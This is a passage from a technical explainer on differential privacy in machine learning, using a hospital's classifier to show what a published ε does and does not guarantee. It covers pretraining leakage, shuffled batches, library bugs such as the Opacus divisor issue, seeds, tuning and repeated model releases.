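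One of Humphries and colleagues' own results supports this reading. When at least three-quarters of the training records came from men, the membership advantage could be negative. Income was easier to predict for women, so the loss-threshold attack tended to flag women as members even when the network had trained only on men. At least in that case, the attack's guesses reflected how easy each group was to predict, not which records the network had trained on.

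In the later version of their 2020 paper, Humphries and colleagues accept much of the reply. They stress that differential privacy is not "broken or flawed" and that the training algorithms satisfy the definition. The disagreement is about what people may conclude from that. A statement such as "at ε = 1, no attacker can be right more than 73% of the time" holds in the standard game, where members and non-members come from the same population, but it is false as a promise to a patient about what any outsider could find out. If all the hospital's training patients came from one HIV clinic and the model reveals which clinic, the patient is exposed whether or not their own record was used in training.

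The defenders are right about what the patient can control. A patient deciding whether to let the hospital use their record wants to know how much worse off they could be for agreeing. ε limits this however closely the records are related, because the definition compares two fixed datasets. Humphries and colleagues are also right that an attacker trying to infer membership doesn't care which patients' records revealed it.

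Group privacy gives useful limits for small groups. If a family of four always enrols together, with one record each, a per-record ε of 0.25 gives the family ε = 1. An ε small enough to hide what a hospital's 10,000 patients have in common would be useless, because the model could learn nothing from them.

Pooling can help with larger groups. If the hospital trains on a random sample of patients from many institutions, identifying those institutions reveals much less about any one patient. In the shuffled versions of Humphries and colleagues' experiments, the attacks generally stayed within the usual limit. They slightly exceeded it on the heart data, which Humphries and colleagues attribute to the small number of patients and to drawing members and non-members without replacement.

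### Learning about a person from other people

An outsider can also learn about a patient who was never in the data. Suppose the hospital's classifier shows that 80% of people with a certain pattern of blood values have a liver disease, and the outsider knows that their neighbour has this pattern. The outsider may then raise their estimate of the neighbour's chance of having the disease from 2% to 80%. This could harm the neighbour as much as a leaked record would, but the hospital would have published nearly the same classifier with or without the neighbour's data.

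Differential privacy permits this kind of inference by design, since finding such patterns is the purpose of medical research. If the outsider could draw the same conclusion from a model trained without the person's data, they learned it from the population. If the conclusion depended on that person's data, ε limits how much the model could have contributed to it.

The two are harder to tell apart for rare conditions, where a pattern may come from only a few training patients and strong privacy will tend to hide it. Humphries and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for vulnerable groups than for others.

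### Pretraining data behind a private model

Many developers start from a model someone else has trained and use differential privacy only when adapting it to their own data. The published ε then covers only that data. Private fine-tuning does not erase what a model has already memorised, which Sinha and colleagues gave as a reason for training VaultGemma privately from the beginning.

Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how much pretraining data remains detectable after finetuning in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-100 without differential privacy, then replaced its last layer and trained the new layer with DP-SGD to sort images into broader categories. The attacker could query only the finetuned model and tried to determine whether an image was in the pretraining data.

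LiRA uses the probability a model gives to the correct label, but an adapted model may no longer have the original label among its outputs. Abascal and colleagues therefore used all of the adapted model's output probabilities. They put 128 reference models through both stages of training, and each target image was in the first-stage data for about half of them. For each target image, they then trained a classifier to distinguish the outputs of models trained on it from the outputs of the rest.

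The table shows the attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the third column, the target image was also in the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning | Image in the pretraining data only | Image in both datasets | Highest TPR if ε covered both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 5.7% | not reported | no limit |
| ε = 1 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 0.27% |
| ε = 0.5 | 3.3% | 2.5% | 0.16% |

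Making the fine-tuning private reduced the attack's success by less than half, and halving ε made almost no difference. For comparison, a direct LiRA attack on the original model identified 15.6% of members.

The third column matters most to someone whose data the fine-tuning was supposed to protect. The TPR there was more than fifteen times the limit that the stated ε seems to imply. The guarantee still held, because it limits only the effect of including the image in fine-tuning from the same starting weights, and those weights already depended on the image. A patient whose scan is in both the hospital's data and an earlier public collection could be exposed in the same way.

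Retraining more of the network makes the earlier data harder to detect but doesn't remove all trace of it. In another experiment, without differential privacy, the attack's TPR fell from 20.7% when only the last layer was new to 7.7% when fine-tuning updated 96% of the parameters. Someone who downloads the weights may do better than Abascal and colleagues' attacker, who could only query the model. If the hospital trained only the last layer, the file contains all the earlier layers unchanged.

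The attack needs similar data for both stages, and training reference models from scratch takes a lot of compute for large models. Abascal and colleagues partly avoided this by fine-tuning many copies of a public language model with 283 million parameters. Without differential privacy, their attack identified up to 3.4% of the pretraining passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Smaller parts of a system can also fall outside the guarantee. VaultGemma splits text into tokens with the same tokenizer as earlier Google models. Sinha and colleagues describe this tokenizer as non-private, so VaultGemma's ε doesn't cover the data Google used to build the tokenizer.

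### Prompts entered after release

The guarantee also doesn't cover what people type into a model once it is in use. If a clinic pastes a patient's notes into a language model trained with differential privacy, ε doesn't limit what happens to those notes, because they weren't in the training data.

Systems that run language models often store activations to save computation. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, describes these activations as in effect a complete copy of the prompt. Bell cites Nikolaou and colleagues, who proved that different prompts almost certainly produce different activations in the usual type of language model, and who developed an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. Bell's own method exactly recovered 94% of test passages from the activations of GPT-2, an older language model.

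Bell tested 1,536 ways of protecting stored activations by adding Gaussian noise to a single layer, and found none that was both moderately private and moderately useful.

Using a model doesn't change its weights, so an outsider who has only the published weights can't recover the prompts users send it. The risk comes from whoever runs the model and from anyone who gains access to their logs or stored activations. If the developer later trains on the prompts, they become training data and need their own guarantee.

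## What must be true of the training process?

A privacy accountant calculates ε for an idealised version of DP-SGD from a few settings, such as the noise multiplier and the number of steps. That ε holds for the hospital's model only if the hospital's software picked batches, clipped gradients and drew noise as the proof assumes. The hospital also has to account for any other use of the patients' data that affected what it published.

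### Shuffled batches

The usual calculation of ε assumes that each record enters each batch independently, with probability q. Many programs instead shuffle the dataset, split it into batches of equal size, and reshuffle after each pass. Shuffling is faster because independent sampling fetches records from all over a dataset that may not fit in memory, and it produces batches of varying size, while graphics processors work best with batches of constant size. According to Ertan and van Dijk, most practical implementations of DP-SGD shuffle but report ε as if they had sampled independently.

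At the hospital, independent sampling would leave a given patient out of about 37% of passes through the data. Shuffling puts the patient in exactly one of the 100 batches on every pass, and equal batch sizes can make that batch easier to spot. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited an extreme case in which every other record pushes the model by the same amount in one direction and the target pushes the opposite way. Before noise is added, the pushes add up to the same total in every batch except the one with the target. With independent sampling, the totals would vary anyway because batch sizes would vary.

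For a single pass with 100 batches and σ = 1, like one of the hospital's fifty passes, the usual calculation gives ε = 0.73 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The audit showed the true ε was at least 4.01. If the attacker knew which batch contained the target, ε would be 4.4, so shuffling added very little privacy here.

Annamalai and colleagues then audited 101 combinations of settings from two published projects and found a substantial gap in two-thirds of them. The table gives the largest gap for some of the datasets.

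| Task | ε if batches were independent | Measured ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Generating conversation | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| Recognising types of places in photographs | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The attacker behind these figures saw every update and controlled every gradient. In a more realistic test, Annamalai and colleagues trained a small classifier on 10,000 images and let the attacker plant only the target's gradient and, in each of the other batches, one opposing gradient. At a claimed ε of 1, they measured an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. When the attacker could plant only the target's gradient, the measured ε stayed below the claimed one in every setting. The results show that the hospital couldn't defend the ε it had published, but they don't show that an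 outsider with the hospital's file would gain anything from the shuffling, because none of these attackers was limited to the final model.

Some programs also shuffle incompletely, either by shuffling records only within a small buffer or by forming the batches first and then shuffling their order. At a claimed ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 0.09 for a full shuffle, 0.29 for a buffer of 1,000 records out of 10,000, and 1.00 for shuffling ready-made batches. They found code that shuffles ready-made batches in 2.6% of the relevant files in public code repositories, although that code was for ordinary, non-private training.

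Other ways of choosing batches also need their own calculations. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ε is about 1 with independent sampling but above 10 when each batch is a random sample of fixed size. A trainer could realistically choose the settings in this example.

A hospital that has already trained with shuffled batches can still make a valid privacy claim by assuming that the attacker knows the order of the batches. If it compares training on a patient's record with training on a blank record in its place, each patient affects 50 known steps, which gives the μ of 7.1 calculated earlier. Reducing μ to 1 would take about seven times as much noise. Ertan and van Dijk describe newer methods that assign each record to batches at random. These methods are nearly as convenient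 as shuffling and have their own privacy calculations, so they may be the better choice for a new model.

### Coding errors

DP-SGD has to clip each patient's gradient before adding the gradients. If a programmer instead clips the average gradient of each batch of 100, the code still runs normally and the model may train well. But one patient with an enormous gradient can reverse the average, changing it by up to 2C. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of only σC/100, so with σ = 1, μ for that step is 200 instead of 1.

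*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* describes errors in clipping and noise as common and hard to detect. Its auditors see every update and use the known form of the noise, so they need two training runs instead of thousands. They found errors in differentially private training code that earlier audits had missed.

An audit of this kind shows that something is wrong but not which line of code to fix. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, built a tool that looks inside the program:

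1. It runs the program on a small dataset and records the input and output of every step that adds noise.
2. It adds, removes or replaces a record and runs the program again with the same random numbers. Each noisy step now returns the output from the first run.
3. It compares the two runs. The inputs to a noisy step may differ only by the amount that the program allows for one record, and everything outside those steps should be identical.

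Tests of 12 open-source libraries found 13 privacy violations, mostly in tools for statistics and synthetic data rather than in DP-SGD. One program made a clipped copy of the data but calculated its result from the unclipped original. In another, some settings reduced the noise to zero. A third ran two noisy calculations that each had a privacy loss of ε, but counted only one. A fourth read the list of possible labels from the training data, so its output could show that somebody in the data had a rare diagnosis.

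Missing values were also a problem, because they can pass through the clipping step unchanged. Computers often store them as "not a number", and a test of whether such a value exceeds a limit returns false. Of the libraries that Cebere and colleagues tested for this, only Google's handled such inputs correctly every time.

The tests stopped at the first error in each program, so there may be more. They found no violations in several libraries, including JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, but that result applies only to the datasets tested. The developers were told about the errors and may have corrected some since.

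### The 2026 "corrected analysis"

One of the 13 violations was in Opacus, Meta's widely used library for DP-SGD. After adding noise to the sum of the gradients, Opacus divides by a batch size calculated from the dataset's size. If neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one record, the dataset's size is itself private, and the division can leak it.

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that this undermines the usual guarantee much more broadly. The standard proof covers the noisy sum, and dividing that sum by a fixed number is harmless post-processing. But the program divides by Nq, where N is the number of records and q is the sampling rate, so the divisor depends on the data. With one more patient, it becomes (N + 1)q, and the noise in every parameter is multiplied by N/(N + 1).

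An attacker can't see such a tiny change in one parameter, but may see it in millions. From n noisy numbers, they can estimate the noise level with a relative error of about 1/√(2n). The two possible levels differ by about 1/N, so the division alone separates the two cases by roughly

μ ≈ √(2n) / N

per step. For the hospital, with 10,000 patients and a million parameters, this is 0.14. Over 5,000 visible steps it adds up to 10, compared with the 0.93 that the standard calculation gives for the whole run. This assumes that the attacker can separate the noise from the gradients.

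Wang and colleagues prove that for a single step, the guarantee they can derive weakens as the number of parameters grows. Their analysis is exact only when every batch contains the whole dataset, and in that case the leakage exceeds the standard guarantee. For smaller batches, their curves show only that the leakage might exceed it. The argument from the noise level suggests that it often does, because a large network has many directions that no patient's gradient affects, and the attacker sees only noise in those directions.

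Their experiments are very different from normal training. They audited single steps of four published methods on datasets of four and five records, with σ = 10, and measured more leakage than the standard guarantee allows for every method. They acknowledge that their audit is too slow for large datasets and doesn't cover training over many steps.

Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number, so adding one patient usually leaves the divisor unchanged, in which case the standard guarantee applies. But a hospital with exactly 10,000 patients and q = 0.01 would divide by 100 with the target patient and by 99 without. Wang and colleagues calculate that in such cases the guarantee can be much weaker than claimed, even with 140,200 records. An earlier audit had found a discrepancy only for small datasets, where Opacus reported an ε of about 1.2 and the auditors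 measured about 2.5.

Lebeda and colleagues had pointed out the problem with the division earlier but had not fully analyzed it. There seems to be no published reply to Wang and colleagues yet.

The flaw is real under the add-or-remove definition, but it is limited and easy to fix. The division leaks the number of records but not their contents. That number reveals whether the target's record was included only if the attacker already knows how many other patients there were. If the hospital chooses the divisor in advance, without looking at the data, the standard proof for DP-SGD applies. Cebere and colleagues likewise recommend that libraries ask the user for the dataset size, or release it with noise and include that release in the privacy accounting.

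### Noise that an attacker can't reconstruct

Computers usually produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting value called a *seed*, so anyone who knows the seed can generate the same numbers. Researchers often publish seeds so that others can repeat their experiments, but the seed of a private training run must stay secret, because an attacker who has it and knows the other records can rerun the training to test whether the target's record was included. If only the seed for choosing batches leaks, the damage is smaller but still serious, with the hospital's μ rising from 0.93 to 7.1.

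A secret seed can still be too easy to guess. If the hospital publishes one noisy average generated from a 32-bit seed, an attacker who knows the other records can try all 4.3 billion or so possible seeds and check which one reproduces the published digits exactly. For a neural network, testing each seed would require repeating the whole training run, so the search would be impractical for someone with only the final model. But the definition of differential privacy doesn't limit the attacker's computing power, so a private run needs a cryptographic random number generator and a seed too long to guess.

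Cebere and colleagues' testing tool saves and restores the state of the random number generator, which is possible because most libraries use ordinary generators. A hospital would need repeatable randomness to run its tests, but would have to train the model it publishes with randomness that can't be repeated.

Rounding causes a different problem, because the proof assumes that noise can take any value and a computer can represent only some values. Suppose the average cholesterol is 5.000 mmol/L with the target patient and 5.001 with a different patient in their place, and the program can produce noise only in multiples of 0.002. The published average will then end in an even digit if the target was included and an odd digit if not, so an attacker can tell which with certainty, however much noise the hospital adds. The gaps between the numbers a real computer can represent are far smaller,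 but an attacker can read every digit in the file.

The remedy is to round the true average to a grid, then add noise from a distribution defined on the same grid. Both datasets can then produce the same outputs, though the privacy accounting must allow for the small change that rounding makes. In their guide to auditing, Annamalai and colleagues note that tools for formally verifying privacy code usually don't check the built-in noise functions, so they can miss this kind of flaw. The privacy proof doesn't cover a model trained with flawed noise, although exploiting the flaw through the final model would probably be much harder than through a single average, because thousands of later steps mix up the digits.

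### Tuning and data preparation

Trainers usually train several versions of a model with different learning rates, clipping lengths and network sizes, then publish the one that works best. The choice depends on the patients' data, so it can leak information even if the hospital deletes the other versions.

Suppose one training run with ε = 1 produces a model that scores well with probability 0.73 if the target patient is in the data and 0.27 if not. The hospital does ten runs and publishes the best model. The published model scores badly only if all ten did, which happens about 4% of the time without the patient and about twice in a million with them. A bad score therefore multiplies the odds that the patient is absent by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the published model has ε = 10.

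Composition always gives a valid limit for a fixed number of runs. For k runs, the limit is kε when δ = 0, or √k · μ for Gaussian privacy. If the hospital tries 20 settings with μ = 0.93 each, the total is about 4.2.

A trainer can do much better by leaving the number of runs to chance. After each run, they stop with probability γ, and at the end they publish the best model so far. Let f be the probability that one run produces a particular model, and G the probability that one run beats that model's score. Ignoring ties, the probability of publishing that model is

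γ · f / (γ + (1 − γ) · G)²

Adding or removing a patient can change f by a factor of at most e^ε. It can change G by the same factor, and so the squared term by at most e^(2ε). The total privacy loss is therefore at most 3ε, whether the trainer does ten runs on average or a thousand. This limit assumes that δ = 0 and that each run's ε covers its score as well as its model, as it does when the hospital scores models on public scans. DP-SGD has δ above zero, so it needs a more complicated formula.

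If the hospital instead scores its models on a separate group of its own patients, the choice of model can leak information about them. The ε for training doesn't cover these patients.

Data preparation can also break the proof. Suppose the hospital rescales each laboratory value by subtracting the average over all its patients. Adding one patient slightly changes the average and therefore everyone else's values, so the datasets that reach DP-SGD differ in all 10,000 records, not one. Removing outliers by eye or reading the range of a measurement from the data causes a similar problem. Cebere and colleagues found that dpmm, a library for generating artificial data, read ranges from the data, so one patient with an extreme value could change the range it used for everyone.

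The hospital can avoid this by using fixed values from outside its data, such as published reference ranges for each blood test. It can also add noise to an average of its own data and count the privacy loss toward the total. Some data-dependent steps, like the filter that Modi and colleagues designed, are safe without extra noise, but each needs its own proof.

### A new model every year

Suppose the hospital retrains its classifier every year on the same patients and publishes each version with μ = 1. For Gaussian privacy, two releases combine as

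μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²)

so after k years the total is √k.

| Versions published | Total μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 6.6 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 2.24 | 11.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 17.9 | 53% |

Each year's announcement could truthfully give the same μ, even though a patient whose data was used to train all ten versions had very little protection left. To keep the ten-year total at 1, each version would need μ = 0.32.

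An outsider can also compare versions of the model to infer membership. If a patient's data is added in the second year and little else changes, the first model is an almost perfect reference model for that patient, because it has the same design, the same settings and nearly the same training data as the second. With ordinary training, an outsider could run the patient's record through both models and check whether the loss fell by more than it did for similar patients. If a patient asks the hospital to remove their data, a rise in the loss on their record can reveal the removal in the same way.

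Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from these comparisons. The patient who joined in the second year took part in only one of the two releases, so their total is still μ = 1, and the first model counts as something the attacker already knew. A patient who withdraws after two versions keeps a total of 1.41, because the hospital can't recall files that people have downloaded. If the hospital trained even one version without differential privacy, no useful guarantee covers the patients in that version, however it trained the others.

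A published checkpoint gives an attacker another version of the model from the same training run. In the earlier one-parameter example with σ = 10 and 100 steps, a record used only in the first step had μ = 0.1 if the attacker saw every step and 0.01 if they saw only the final parameter. If the trainer also publishes the parameter after step 4, noise from only four steps obscures the record's effect there, so μ rises from 0.01 to 1/(10 × √4) = 0.05.

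A trainer can also publish a checkpoint by accident. If the hospital starts each year's training from last year's weights, every version it releases is a checkpoint of one long run. The ε from composition still holds if the hospital adds up the privacy loss from all the years, but a smaller ε no longer holds if it depends on the intermediate steps staying hidden.

### What to disclose with a claimed ε

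An outsider can't read ε off the weights, but can recalculate it if the hospital publishes enough about how it trained the model:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether ε covers a scan or a patient, and whether neighbouring datasets add, remove or replace one | The same run has a different ε under each definition |
| δ, and preferably μ or the full trade-off curve | One value of ε leaves out most of the guarantee |
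| Noise multiplier, sampling probability, number of steps, and the accountant | These are enough to repeat the calculation |
| How the program formed its batches, and what it divided by | Shuffling or a data-dependent divisor can invalidate the result |
| Training code, library versions, and the type of random number generator | Others can look for errors in clipping and noise |
| Number of tuning runs, how the hospital chose among them, and how it prepared the data | Each choice based on private data has a cost |
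| Earlier models and statistics from the same patients, any published checkpoints, and the source of the starting weights | The reader can work out a total and see which data it leaves out |

For example, if the hospital reports independent batches with q = 0.01, 5,000 steps and σ = 1, a reader can get μ ≈ 0.93 from the formula for secret batches and convert it to ε ≈ 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the hospital claimed ε = 1 with those settings, the reader would know something was wrong. The hospital can publish all of this while keeping the seed, the batches and the unpublished checkpoints secret.

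Recalculating ε shows that the claim follows from the stated settings, but not that the hospital used them. To know that it did, the outsider has to trust the hospital or an independent auditor with access to the code and the training run. Cryptographic proofs may eventually help, because they can show, without exposing the data, that a program followed a published description. But as Cebere and colleagues point out, such proofs can't show that the described algorithm has the privacy its designers claim, so someone would still have to check the mathematics.
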